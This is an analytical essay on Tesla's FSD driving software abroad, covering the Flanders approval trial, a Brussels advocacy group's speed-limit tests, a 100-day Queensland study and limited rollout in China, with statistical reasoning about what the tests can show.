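Basenor's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a newer European dataset. Tesla claims a safety ratio of 4.1 for FSD compared with manual driving on the same roads. Comparing the same roads removes one difference between FSD and manual driving, but drivers can still choose when to use FSD on those roads.

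### Five thousand kilometres in Flanders

Belgium supplemented the Dutch tests with local ones. Tesla agreed to drive 5,000 km there with FSD to map the differences between Flemish and Dutch road infrastructure (Alvarez, 2026, *Belgium's Tesla FSD tests surpass 2,000 km, testing fleet adds more units*). The three cars involved had finished by 5 June (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests*), and the Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, signed the approval five days later.

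The trial's purpose was sensible because, if Flanders accepts the Dutch evidence for whatever is the same in both places, it only has to test what differs. The differences could include tram crossings, cycle streets, the signs that mark built-up areas, and the layout of roadworks. The trial was also useful because Belgium is not among the eight European countries where Tesla had driven the most test and training miles.

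The 5,000 km trial was short. By the rule of three, completing it without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above one in about 1,700 km. An owner who drives 15,000 km a year with FSD could still encounter about nine failures a year. If the policy made a dangerous error every 5,000 km on average, the trial would have had a 37% chance of encountering none.

The total distance also matters less than the number of encounters with each Flemish feature. If FSD drove 20 cycle streets without an error, that would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on no more than 14% of them. Three cars could visit 20 cycle streets in a few days on routes planned for that purpose, whereas 5,000 km of ordinary driving might include very few.

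Reports after the approval suggest that the trial had not settled questions about safety. OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that De Ridder approved FSD despite internal warnings about safety risks and limited local testing. It also says that the system struggled with Belgian traffic conditions and mentions traffic violations and an accident.

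The approval also covered more than the trial had set out to map. Belga's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* (2026) describes it as an approval for Belgian roads, which include those of the Brussels region. Brussels has its own general speed limit of 30 km/h, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, except on certain major roads, where the limit is 50 or 70 km/h, and in residential zones, where it is 20 km/h.

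### Thirty-kilometre zones in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested FSD on low-speed streets in July 2026, driving about 400 km over three days. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), which the group published in September, reports that FSD exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region. Its average speed on those sections was 44 km/h, and higher where traffic flowed freely. In residential zones, it exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of cases.

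The car's screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it then often displayed a limit of 50, according to Johanna.be and Claims Journal (2026). The headline of the Claims Journal article, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, suggests instead that the car misread the signs. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones.

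So in many cases FSD read the sign correctly and then replaced the limit with a wrong one. It may have applied the sign only to the next stretch of road, then returned to 50 km/h, a common limit in European towns. If so, the problem is the same as with Montréal's ban on right turns on red, where the rule still applies when the sign is out of view. The system would have to remember the zone or get the correct limit from a map, since better sign recognition wouldn't solve this.

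An average of 44 km/h is consistent with a system that either uses an incorrect limit of 50 km/h or uses the correct limit of 30 km/h but may exceed it by 50%, up to 45 km/h. Tesla's system once allowed this margin, but Tesla cut it to 10% after pressure from France, Germany and other countries. In a 30 km/h zone, the new margin allows up to 33 km/h if the system uses the correct limit, but still allows 55 km/h if it uses a limit of 50. The wrong limits on the screen suggest that the smaller margin will solve only part of the problem.

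Human drivers in Belgium are not much better. BRF's *Zu schnelles Autofahren bleibt ein Problem* reports a study by the road-safety institute Vias, which found that well over half of them drive too fast in 30 km/h zones. A policy that learns by imitation could pick up this habit from its training data. Regulators then have to decide whether to compare FSD with the law or with local drivers, for whom 55% may be normal.

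Tesla prefers to compare FSD's speed with that of surrounding traffic. It examined 680 moments in Europe when FSD was driving faster than the limit it had detected. In 98% of them, the car was no faster than the median speed of nearby vehicles travelling in the same direction. But Tesla selected only moments when at least one other vehicle was nearby, so the study provides no evidence about empty streets in 30 km/h zones, where Johanna.be's results suggest FSD drives fastest.

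The results on cycle streets have less to do with ordinary driving habits. Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, but FSD repeatedly tried to, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times. It did not display the correct limit of 30 km/h on any of the six cycle streets tested. Six is a small sample, but if FSD got the limit right on more than 39% of such streets, six failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

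The test's percentages don't describe Belgian driving as a whole, because Johanna.be is an advocacy group, tested for only three days, and chose streets that matter to pedestrians and cyclists. It also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. FSD's general behaviour around cyclists therefore seems to have transferred to Brussels, but not its handling of the specific rule about overtaking them.

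Johanna.be sent its report to RDW and the Flemish ministry and asked them to reconsider their approvals. RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring, and that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all the relevant information. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesman for the ministry, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". Tesla did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

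Lesenne is right that the driver is responsible, but that responsibility is harder to exercise when FSD displays the wrong speed limit. A driver who trusts the screen has no reason to intervene at 44 km/h. The learning he describes may correct these errors in new versions of the software, but it could also introduce others that neither RDW nor the Flemish ministry has assessed.

### Queensland and China

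In Australia, unlike in continental Europe, Tesla's FSD has to drive on the left. Zuduo Zheng, a transport researcher at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues drove a Tesla Model Y with FSD every day for more than 100 days. *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports more than 500 safety-critical events. The car never completed a trip without an intervention.

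The count includes events in which the driver had to intervene and events that only revealed an important limitation. Zheng gives no total distance, so we cannot compare the count with an intervention rate from another country. He also found that FSD often drove smoothly and with a precision that people would struggle to match.

Left-hand traffic is not among the recurring problems Zheng describes. School zones, where a lower speed limit applies only at certain times, were among the worst, and the researchers had to intervene there more than 90% of the time. Once, FSD obeyed the school limit in the evening, long after it had ended. The car also struggled with complex roundabouts, places where two lanes merge into one, steep streets full of parked cars, and bad weather that hid the lane markings. It mistook people on e-scooters for pedestrians. On one small bridge it weaved from side to side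 almost every time. When a car ahead stopped near a railway crossing, Zheng had to brake hard because FSD might otherwise have stopped on the tracks.

Most of these events happened in everyday situations, which is a problem for anyone relying on supervision but makes the failures easier to measure. A developer needs only a few days of driving to measure a failure that happens in nine out of ten school zones.

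There is less evidence from China. Tesla launched the system there in 2025, but it was still available only on a limited basis in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). Claims Journal reports that Tesla began sending the software to some more cars on 4 December. Regulatory hurdles had delayed Tesla's plans, so we can infer little from the slow expansion about how well the policy drives on Chinese roads. Intervention rates by city, from before and after training on Chinese data, would be much more informative.

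### Separating national differences from ordinary errors

A failure abroad isn't necessarily caused by a difference between countries. The clearest case of a national difference is the Belgian cycle street, where a rule forbids a manoeuvre that is normal elsewhere. Tests in other countries could not have shown whether FSD would follow that rule. The 30 km/h zones are a mixed case because the general limit in Brussels is a local rule, but FSD's tendency to drive as fast as the surrounding traffic is part of its design, and Tesla asked for an exemption to allow it.

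Stop signs were also among FSD's weakest points on the European routes, though probably for reasons that have little to do with Europe. An earlier version also failed to stop completely on Musk's demonstration drive in America, so the problem may predate the European deployment. European signs could still make it worse, and the layout of some cities may explain their higher failure rates.

Several of the Queensland failures could have happened in the United States too. Australian law doesn't account for a car weaving on a bridge or failing to leave room at a railway crossing. American roads also have worn markings and school zones that apply only at certain hours. Merging is harder to classify because it depends on local rules and on how much room other drivers leave.

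Neither the Brussels test nor the Queensland test included a matching set of drives in the United States. To isolate the effect of changing country, researchers would have to run the same software version on similar streets in, for example, California and Queensland, with the same drivers and the same definition of a failure. Most of the Queensland failures would be due to the move if FSD needed an intervention in only 10% of Californian school zones, but to a general weakness if it also needed one in 90% of them.
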